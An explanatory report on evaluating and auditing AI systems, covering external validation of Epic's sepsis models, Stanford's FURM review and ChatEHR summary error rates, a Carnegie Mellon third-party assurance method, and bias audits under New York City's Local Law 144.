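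Later work on the original model supports the point about timing. A study by Kamran and colleagues, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, found that the model beat random guessing before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but did worse when the researchers counted only its earlier predictions. The model also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations.

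### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its training data labels sepsis using a consensus clinical definition (Sepsis-3) instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had just switched to it. None of the researchers worked for Epic. In a video call, Epic gave them its own figures for the model, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the four health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

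| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time Epic's figures were reasonably accurate, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same sites, so a vendor's figure that is about right for one hospital can be far too high for another.

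MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUC but a lower predictive value than Oregon because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. Of every 1,000 encounters there, about 18 involve sepsis. The alarm catches 11 of these and goes off falsely for about 39 other patients. In Oregon, 64 per 1,000 involve sepsis, and the alarm catches 38 of these and goes off falsely for about 112 other patients. Oregon's staff deal with nearly three times as many false alarms, but a larger share of their alerts are correct.

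The last column shows a limitation that the other measures don't capture. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. If Michigan's excluded cases count as misses, the alarm catches about 42% of sepsis cases there instead of 60%.

Alert burden is still high. The figures in the table are calculated per encounter, so the model has many chances to flag a patient correctly: the typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. Wong and colleagues also judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case, and the AUC falls to between 0.75 and 0.85. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

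A check by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the model did disproportionately badly. The study did not measure whether the alarm saves lives. The reported accuracy may also be somewhat too high, because the alarm was already in use. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used.

### Stanford's review before purchase

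Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients. At Stanford Health Care, this is one step in a broader procedure. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes that procedure. FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable AI models. The hospital's data science team requires an assessment of every AI system that anyone proposes to deploy, and carries it out with clinicians, ethicists, financial analysts and IT staff. A clinician, a researcher who built the model, or a vendor may propose a system.

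In the first stage, the team asks what problem the system would solve and whether it is worth solving in this way. They map the workflow from the model's output to the action someone takes on it, and look for existing alternatives. They then do three analyses, in any order: they simulate how much good the system would do with the staff available, project its costs and revenue against current practice, and examine its ethics under the headings of responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoidance of harm, and patient autonomy. For the ethics analysis, they interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and look for "value collisions", where these groups want different things from the system.

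The second stage covers technical feasibility. The team specifies how to train and test the model on the hospital's own data, where it will run, and who will own it. One person is responsible for the budget, another for the clinical workflow, and a third for the software.

The third stage is planning for what happens after launch. In a "silent" deployment, the model runs on live patients but nobody sees its output, so the team can compare its predictions with what happens before anyone acts on the predictions. A "loud" deployment follows, with random assignment if possible. The monitoring plan specifies what to measure, how often, and under what conditions to update or retire the model.

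After each stage, the team explains its report to the people who proposed the system. A committee of hospital and medical school leaders also reads the report and decides which projects get money and staff.

### Six proposals, two approvals

By 2024 the team had completed first-stage assessments of six systems.

| Proposed system | Patients a year | Projected finances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
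| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | Pays for itself | Went ahead |
| Better documentation and billing codes for inpatients | about 35,000 | Pays for itself | Went ahead |
| Estimating coronary calcium from CT scans | about 5,800 | Pays for itself | Did not advance; no reason given |
| Identifying hospital-acquired sepsis | about 2,700 | Needs support | Missed cases would cost too much relative to the benefit |
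| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs support | Required full-time nurses for few patients |
| Screening for a type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs support | Too few patients for the cost |

All three stated refusals were based on cost relative to benefit. An accuracy test would not have revealed this problem, which is useful to know about before spending the $200,000 or more that Callahan and colleagues cite for integrating one model into a workflow. Nigam Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist, said in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) that the aim is to avoid "pilotitis", in which a hospital runs repeated trials that lead nowhere. A refusal need not be final, since the cancer proposal could become worthwhile if it included more types of cancer.

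The approvals are harder to interpret. Callahan and colleagues describe a worthy project as one that helps many patients, is financially sustainable, and has only those ethical concerns that the hospital can monitor or fix. The calcium tool would reach four times as many patients as the arterial screening and pay for itself, but it did not advance. Ethics reviewers asked who would be responsible for acting on its scores, which may have been the obstacle. The hospital went ahead with the documentation tool, although reviewers noted that it could raise bills and therefore the amount patients pay themselves.

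### The artery screening in detail

Peripheral arterial disease narrows the arteries that supply the limbs, usually the legs. It often goes undiagnosed until late, when some patients need an amputation. The proposed model estimates the risk for patients aged 50 or over who have a primary care doctor at Stanford. If the risk is high, the doctor receives an alert and can order an ankle-brachial test, which compares blood pressure in the ankle and the arm. Some patients then see a specialist.

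To simulate usefulness, the team gave each outcome a multiplier on the patient's remaining years of life. A healthy, untreated person scores 1. A patient with moderate disease scores 0.85 without medication and 0.90 with it. A patient with severe disease scores 0.60 without surgery and 0.68 with it. A healthy person who takes the medication scores 0.95, so one unnecessary prescription cancels the benefit of one correct prescription.

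The team then compared each workflow with two extremes: treating nobody, and a world without limits on staff.

Share of possible benefit achieved = (U_workflow − U_nobody) / (U_no limits − U_nobody)

Here U is the average multiplier across patients. Suppose four patients with severe disease visit on the same day, and surgery would raise each one's multiplier by 0.08, a total of 0.32. If the specialist can see only two patients a day, no model can achieve more than 0.16, or 50% of that total. If a weaker model leads the specialist to see one healthy person and one patient with severe disease, the gain is 0.08, or 25%.

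The simulation showed the same kind of limit. When the specialist could see two patients a day, letting nurses follow up more than three flagged patients a day brought no further benefit. When alerts went to doctors instead, the best model, a deep neural network, did better than referring everyone only if doctors read more than 40% of their alerts. Below that, the specialist had room for most of the referrals, so choosing between patients mattered less. The team assumed that doctors ignore alerts at random and that nurses never ignore them, but acknowledged that the second assumption might be wrong.

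The published report redacts the dollar amounts in its financial projection but keeps the reasoning. Much of the revenue would come from heart and artery procedures on newly diagnosed patients. A significant part of the margin would come from ankle-brachial tests on patients whom the model had flagged wrongly, and the report warns that insurers may object to this. False alarms therefore improve the model's business case, even though they are technical errors and waste patients' time. The team was right to disclose this, because anyone who relies on the projection needs to know it.

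The ethics section is less thorough than the method suggests it should be. The reviewers ask good questions, including who will track the model's use and what safety testing would mean here. One stated aim was to find more missed cases among patients who are not white men, but the patients to be screened are mostly white, and nobody knew whether the other groups would be large enough to show benefit or harm. The reviewers interviewed only the leaders of the design team and state that they did not capture other stakeholders' views, so they were unlikely to find conflicts of values.

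The first-stage report recommended going ahead with planning, and the second-stage report recommended a silent deployment. But the second report specifies a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, even though the deep neural network had performed better in the simulation. The published reports don't explain the change. The simulated models differed strongly in the proposed workflow, which sends alerts to doctors, so the usefulness estimate may not apply to the model the hospital planned to run.

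### Language models under the same rules

The team adapted the method for systems that produce text. Stanford assessed only the ethics of using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages before allowing a pilot. ChatEHR, which lets staff ask a language model questions about a patient's full record, was a larger test of the method. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford built, assessed and released it. FURM is now part of a hospital-wide procedure that runs from identifying a problem to monitoring the result, as Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) also reports.

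Hospital staff use ChatEHR through automations and a chat window, which need different tests. Seven automations each perform a fixed task, such as flagging patients who may be suitable for hospice care, so clinicians can label a set of cases in advance and the team can rerun them whenever a model changes. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice flags on which they gave feedback. The acceptable predictive value for an automation depends on who has to deal with its false alarms. The target for one that looks for infections after surgery is only 10%, slightly below the predictive value that made the original sepsis alarm so burdensome, but this automation is designed to flag broadly, and trained reviewers check what it finds.

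The chat window has no fixed task, so the team studied what users did with it. Summaries were the most common request. The assessors split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the record. They called a claim a hallucination if the record did not support it, and an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. During the pilot, in July 2025, 447 summaries averaged 2.49 such errors each. Typical errors involved the order of events, numerical values, or who had done what. The team presented the pilot's findings to the hospital's leaders, who approved a release to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians that September. In the first three months after launch, a sample of 719 summaries averaged 2.33 errors each, and half had two or more.

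Shah and colleagues name no error rate that would have stopped the release. In a required training video, Stanford tells users to verify the output. Only about 5% of users send feedback, so the sampling of summaries is much better evidence of quality than the thumbs-up rate.

The financial projection for the chat window starts with about 100 daily users who ask three questions each. If each answer saves 10 minutes, they save 50 hours a day. At $120 an hour, every day of the year, that comes to $2.2 million, against about $20,000 in model fees plus staff time that the team did not price. But the 10 minutes is an assumption, and the calculation does not subtract the time users spend checking answers. If each answer saved two minutes instead, the benefit would fall to about $440,000. The paper also acknowledges that the time saved often comes in pieces too short for other work.

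The team's projections for the automations improve over time as it replaces early guesses with observed use. One automation identifies patients who could move to a lower-acuity unit. It supports about 1,700 transfers a year, and the beds it frees bring in at least $2.4 million. Another automation, for hospice eligibility, saves about 6,570 staff hours a year, but Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit and could not easily convert those hours into money.

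### Who was in a position to judge

The Michigan researchers had the clinical and statistical knowledge to see that the definition of sepsis mattered, and they were free to publish an unwelcome result. They worked for a health system that ran Epic's software, which gave them the scores and patient records they needed to test a proprietary model without seeing its formula. In ISO/IEC's terms, this arguably made them closer to a second party than to a third.

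Their weaknesses were timing and lack of authority, since the study appeared about three years after the model's release and no hospital had to act on it. In August 2025, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

Stanford's team can stop a project before it reaches a patient, and it sees staffing limits and financial data that an outside academic would rarely get. But it works for the buyer, and the people who assess tools overlap with those who develop them. Shah contributed to the FURM report on artery screening and also co-wrote *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool* (Ghanzouri, Amal and colleagues, 2022), which developed a Stanford tool for the same purpose. Elsie Gyang Ross, the vascular surgeon who was the simulation team's main source on the workflow,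 was another co-author. With ChatEHR, the people who built the system also measured its errors and estimated its value. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, and a hospital needs people who know its systems well. But they do mean that nobody without a stake has checked choices such as the 10 minutes, and outsiders cannot check the artery projection without the dollar amounts.

Few hospitals could copy the whole procedure. Stanford's own team can complete only one stage a month, and most of its method consists of interviews and custom financial analysis rather than software that others could install. A silent trial is easier to run. At Michigan's 2018–2019 sepsis rate, about 1,500 hospital stays would include 100 cases. If the alarm caught 33 of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to show before launch that the alarm misses more than half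 of cases.

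## A third-party assurance method tried on two systems

Stanford's reviewers know their own hospital and built their method around it. An organisation without such a team has to bring in an outside assessor, who needs a method that works equally well in a hospital, a bank or a housing office. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed such a method and presented it in 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency.

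### Five requirements

Kim and colleagues started from the shortcomings of existing tools for responsible AI and turned them into five requirements for an assurance method:

1. It examines both the process of building and running a system and the outcomes, such as the data, the model and its test results.
2. It covers the system's whole life, from the first proposal to monitoring, and everyone involved, including users and affected people.
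3. It gives the assessor clear instructions instead of broad principles.
4. It leads to specific recommendations for improvement.
5. There is evidence that it is usable and effective in practice.

Few existing tools meet the last requirement. In an earlier review, some of the same researchers found that about two thirds of the tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they work. Kim and colleagues needed trials because careful design alone can't show that a tool works.

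### The four tools

The assessor first finds a named person for each of six roles. Leaders set the goals, designers turn a business or policy need into a technical problem, developers build the model, and deployers pilot it and fit it into existing work. The other two roles are end-users and impacted communities, meaning the people the system affects and those who represent them. One person can have several roles.

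The first tool, the responsibility matrix, is a grid of these roles against the stages of the system's life. Each cell records how involved a role was at a stage, so the assessor knows whom to question most closely and about what. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank for the assessor to fill in, because involvement varies between systems. These entries affect the later grading, since a team earns the top grade for engaging stakeholders only if the stakeholders' actual involvement matched the matrix.

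The second tool is an interview protocol. Everyone answers the same general questions about each stage, such as what they would change about the work. Further questions depend on the role. Leaders say whether they formally assessed the system's value, which alternatives without AI they considered, and what would make them shut it down. Deployers explain how they decide who benefits and who is harmed, and how they would know when to withdraw a model. Affected people answer a few simpler questions, such as how they think the model could affect them. The assessor also collects data, source code, models, results and documentation.

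The third tool, the maturity matrix, is the core of the method. It divides the system's life into five stages and 41 subcategories, and the assessor grades each subcategory twice, once for process and once for outcome. That makes 82 grades, each on a scale from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading). According to DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the project's blank report form, the process grades come from the interviews and the outcome grades from the artefacts. The subcategory "organisational feasibility" is about whether the system fits the way the organisation works:

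| Grade | Process (evidence: interviews) | Outcome (evidence: artefacts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task today or how the system would fit in | The old way is better in every relevant respect |
| 2, basic | The team has looked at how people do the task today, but lacks approval for how the system would fit in | The system matches some good practice, but forces major changes in workflow and fits the business poorly |
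| 3, intermediate | The team has approval for how the system fits in or changes the work, but could have consulted more people or documents | The system matches most good practice and fits the business overall, despite major changes in workflow |
| 4, industry-leading | The team has this approval, and no such gap remains | The system matches existing good practice and fits the business |

This is much more specific than a principle such as "consider the context", but it leaves a lot to judgment. A team could nearly always consult more people, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the team deserves a 3 or a 4.

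The wording also contains a mistake. At four of the five stages, a team gets the top outcome grade for engaging stakeholders when "all of the input from the relevant stakeholders has not been incorporated". The wording for the fifth stage is correct, so the intention is clear, but an assessor who followed the other four literally would reward a team for leaving out stakeholders' input.

The last tool is a report template with rules for turning the grades into a rating. If m is the lowest grade in a stage, then

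stage rating = min(m + 1, 4)

A stage receives a 1 if the assessor could not get the access needed to give every grade. A 1 means "inadequate access", not "very bad". A 2 means that the system falls short of baseline expectations, a 3 that it meets them, and a 4 that it also meets best practice. The overall rating is the lowest of the stage ratings.

A system with 81 grades of 4 and a single grade of 1 therefore gets an overall rating of 2. This avoids the problem with the electricity predictor in Spain, where good scores made up for a zero. The drawback is that every subcategory counts equally, so having no policy on sharing data lowers the rating as much as having no plan for when the model causes harm. The report lists all the grades, so a careful reader can tell these cases apart. The assessor also takes the report's recommendations from the matrix, using the steps described under grade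 2 for a subcategory graded 1, and those under grade 3 for a subcategory graded 2.

### A tagging tool that nobody wanted

Two of the researchers carried out both trials. The company in the first trial has more than 1,000 employees. It had wanted a tool to label business documents with a standard set of tags to speed up later processing. The researchers interviewed four employees: a designer, a developer, someone who was both a developer and a deployer, and a leader. They did not interview any users.

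By then the company had abandoned the tool, and the interviewees mostly explained why. Managers had pushed for the project in order to show that the company was "doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. The tool was meant to help users with their daily work, but the team had not consulted them properly at the start. The designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". It was poorly received in testing, and the company never deployed it. The leader the researchers interviewed had joined later to deal with modelling difficulties and had no part in the original case for the tool.

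These findings are believable, but they are a weak test of the method. The staff knew that the project had failed and had had time to think about why. The researchers also drew on the same interviews to write the first version of the maturity matrix and then applied it to the same tool, so the matrix could be expected to fit.

### A housing tool still in testing

The second trial is more informative because nobody yet knew how the project would turn out. A public agency, also with more than 1,000 employees, was testing an AI system meant to improve how it allocated housing resources. The researchers interviewed seven people: one leader, three end-users, and three people who had each helped design, develop and deploy the system. They had revised the interview questions after the first trial to fill gaps for certain roles and stages.

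One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and knowledge had been lost. The end-user also found it hard to answer questions about work done long before, said that some questions were far outside their usual way of thinking, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The researchers did not interview anyone in need of housing, although they had the most to lose from a bad allocation.

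Kim and colleagues ran no functional tests for comparison. A functional test of the tagging tool would have compared its tags with correct ones, and a test of the housing tool might have compared its predictions with past cases.

| Problem | System | Would a functional test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers wanted to be seen using AI | Tagging | No |
| Little evidence of technical feasibility | Tagging | Partly, once a model existed |
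| Users not properly consulted | Tagging | No |
| No information for users on the model's effects | Housing | No |
| Knowledge lost between teams | Both | No |

In both trials, the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation and examined no other artefacts, so they had no evidence for the outcome half of the matrix. By their own rules, both systems should have received an overall rating of 1 for inadequate access, but Kim and colleagues published no ratings. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an effective external audit needs formal access to the system and a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it. The trials had neither, and are better described as structured interviews about how two projects went.

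The study also had no comparison group. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an expert making a one-off assessment might find similar problems, and that the problems they found match earlier research. They see consistency and the ability to compare systems as the advantages of a standard method. Testing that would require several assessors to grade the same system separately. The paper only checks agreement between two researchers on how they labelled interview transcripts.

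### Six practitioners' opinions

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance, found through their own contacts and referrals. At least two worked for large financial companies. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and included a short presentation of the method. The experts did not use the method themselves, so their answers are predictions.

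The predictions were mostly favourable. Experts said current assessment is largely internal, and the comparable frameworks they knew of were companies' private ones. They thought professionals could learn the method easily, partly because it resembles the internal governance of large organisations. One expert valued a shared understanding of "what good looks like".

The criticisms, some of which also came from people interviewed in the trials, are more useful to anyone who might adopt the method:

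- Time and money: at one to two hours per interview, the housing trial took between 7 and 14 hours of questioning, before any grading or reading of code. Participants suggested keeping the method for high-risk systems, asking people less about stages they know little about, and replacing some interviews with emails.
- Flexibility: real projects go back and forth between stages that the matrix treats as separate, and people understand words such as "harm", "data" and even "AI system" differently. An assessor has to adapt the questions without changing what they measure. One expert also warned that the criteria would go out of date without a plan for revising them.
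- Timing: the tagging project would have been cheaper to stop before anyone built the tool, and people leave or forget. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation with little money should have its assessment early.

The method is harder to apply as written early in a project. At the proposal stage there is no model to inspect, and most of the 82 grades concern work that hasn't started. None of the four overall ratings means "too early to tell". Kim and colleagues would ideally repeat the assessment after every stage, which would solve this problem but make the first one worse.

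### Good process and good systems

A test result describes one version of a system, but the organisation's practices also affect every later version. These practices include who checks new data, who would notice drift and who can switch the system off. An assessor can also examine process before there is anything to test. Kim and colleagues argue that AI audits have rarely made organisations answer for their systems. They cite earlier work by Birhane and others, who attribute this partly to auditors concentrating on the model's outputs without coming to understand the organisation around it.

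A good test result can draw attention away from a bad process. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had obtained its pictures of faces, and those objections led to lawsuits in several places.

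A system can also earn good process grades and still produce bad outcomes, which is the main objection to relying on process. The invented bank could document its choice of data, consult its lending staff and write a monitoring plan, and its model would still refuse 37.5% of the good applicants in the minority group. Many process grades depend on whether the team has "considered" something, and a well-written memo may be enough to show that. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem in audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records, where the criteria are so broad that a certificate risks becoming "cheap talk".

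The matrix offers some protection, because the assessor grades outcomes separately and the lowest grade decides. If the bank had set itself a fairness goal and its model missed it, the outcome grade for meeting requirements would be 1, and the overall rating could not exceed 2, however good the paperwork. But if the bank had never set such a goal, the problem would not show up in this subcategory, and the assessor would have to find it under impact assessment. Several outcome grades also depend on documents and arrangements, such as whether the team has recorded its results or has a system for storing data. The researchers left the outcome column empty in both trials, so they have not shown that this protection works.

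Kim and colleagues also have not tested whether better process leads to better systems, but they describe the study that would be needed. Over several years, assessors would examine a randomly chosen set of systems, help the organisations carry out the recommendations, and then reassess the systems, comparing the results with those of other methods or no intervention.

### Who counts as a third party

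Kim and colleagues chose third-party assessment to avoid conflicts of interest, but they define a third party more broadly than most, as anyone outside the system's own team. Raji and colleagues describe a convention under which another department of the same company is still a first party. Some people call a hired consultant a third party, but the consultant may not count as "external" because the audited company pays them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats anyone under contract to the developer, including the big accounting firms, as a second party. The *glossary of terms* from NTIA, an American government agency, also separates contracted second parties from third parties.

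| Assessor | Kim and colleagues | Raji and colleagues | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another department of the same company | Third party | First party | First party |
| Consultant whom the company pays | Third party | Third party to some, but arguably not external | Second party |
| Independent group with no contract | Third party | External | Third party |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) replaces the labels with a scale from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor. Self-review is at the bottom, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, and then a separate organisation paid by the audited company. At the top is an auditor who is appointed and paid by somebody else and has enforceable rights of access. The Carnegie Mellon definition covers everything above self-review, so its "third-party assurance" could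 come from someone who shares a boss with the developers.

That is a real risk. Raji and colleagues recount that Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Still, CDT, an American digital-rights group, points out (2025) that even the least independent inquiry can produce useful findings. But outsiders have less reason to rely on an internal review, and the label should not hide that.

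The project's report form is stricter than the paper. On the form, the assessors declare that they must be independent of the organisation, which rules out assessors from another department but leaves it unclear whether a paid consultant qualifies.

The researchers who ran the trials came from a university. They were funded by NIST, the American standards agency, and through a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. PwC has an interest in a market for third-party assurance, though nothing suggests that this affected the findings. The researchers' lack of access had a more visible effect. Kim and colleagues attribute the missing artefacts to the fact that outsiders rarely get to see a system's outcomes unless a law requires it. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in other fields, from company accounts to nursing homes, and found that all of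 them gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information.

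## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

The Carnegie Mellon trials depended on two organisations agreeing to take part, whereas New York City requires audits by law. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law and the city's rules also specify how to calculate bias, so two auditors with the same data should get the same number. They do much less to give auditors access to information about the tools. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how the model works.

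### What employers have to do

The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, provided that it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase as relying on the tool's output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. The tool doesn't have to make the final decision, so the law can cover software that sifts CVs, though not software that only transcribes interviews.

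Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the tool. For example, the law applies if a company gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and experience 30%. If the company swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same. Applicants can't see these weights.

A covered employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice explains how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't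 have to provide one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, their selection rates are 20% and 30%. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

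Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing benchmark in American employment law, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would need to select 48 women to reach 0.8. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a ratio just above or below it doesn't establish whether a tool discriminates.

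Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio, such as four-fifths, that a tool must meet. The law requires no specific action after a bad result, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

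The ratio also does not account for sample size. A tool that selects 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men scores the same 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83. The ten-point gap between the selection rates has a margin of error of about 8 points with 200 applicants in each group and about 27 points with 20, so in the smaller sample the gap could easily be chance. The city lets auditors use artificial test data when there are too few real applicants for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has not defined statistical significance.

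### Scores and combined groups

Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate.

This version is weak because few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get an interview, a ratio of 0.25 that the audit would not show.

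Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which the rule calls intersectional categories. A tool can treat women well on average, and Black applicants well on average, and still reject Black women unusually often. The city's rule includes an invented example of a complete audit, from which these rows come:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
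|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men (highest combined group) | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The comparison by sex alone shows almost no gap. Among the 23 ratios in the full example, only the one for Native American women is below 0.8, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report the group's size and rate. The 17 Native American women make up 0.7% of the example's applicants, so an auditor could have omitted their ratio. Leaving out such a noisy number is statistically sensible, but it means the smallest minorities may get no ratio at all.

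### Who may call themselves an independent auditor

The rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the scope of the audit. It then disqualifies anyone who

- has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, even if they have since left;
- is employed by the employer, the employment agency or the vendor at any point during the audit;
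- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of these companies during the audit.

These conditions would exclude the Stanford team that both builds and assesses hospital tools. They would also exclude an assessor from another department of the same company, whom Kim and colleagues would accept as a third party. But the audited company may still choose and pay its auditor, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection. The rule doesn't address whether the auditor hopes to be hired again the next year, a weakness of audits paid for by the audited company that other schemes have tried to remedy.

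The rule doesn't require auditors to have a licence, qualification or experience, and the department doesn't approve them. The calculation takes only simple division, but the auditor also has to decide which data to accept. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave it to auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

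### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask about any audits the students had missed, which added two.

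In total, there were 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both an audit and a notice.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their use falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check such a decision, so a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation. The researchers call this "null compliance".

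The published audits looked favorable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but interviews with people in the audit business suggest that these audits may not have been typical. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report that interviewees said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. The two studies shared some researchers, and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but these auditors were in a position to know about unpublished audits.

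Employers have a reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. At the maximum daily fine, one continuing violation costs $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer their questions, so they could not tell whether it had stopped using the tool.

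### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, a larger study of audit quality, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for civil rights. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that over 98% of them use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated ranking or screening.

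In this sample, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the nine in 386 from the earlier study, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. With so many small groups, some ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance alone.

Missing demographic data was a bigger problem. Applicants often don't give their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits more applicants lacked it than had supplied it. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded race, and all of them belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between two limits:

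selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

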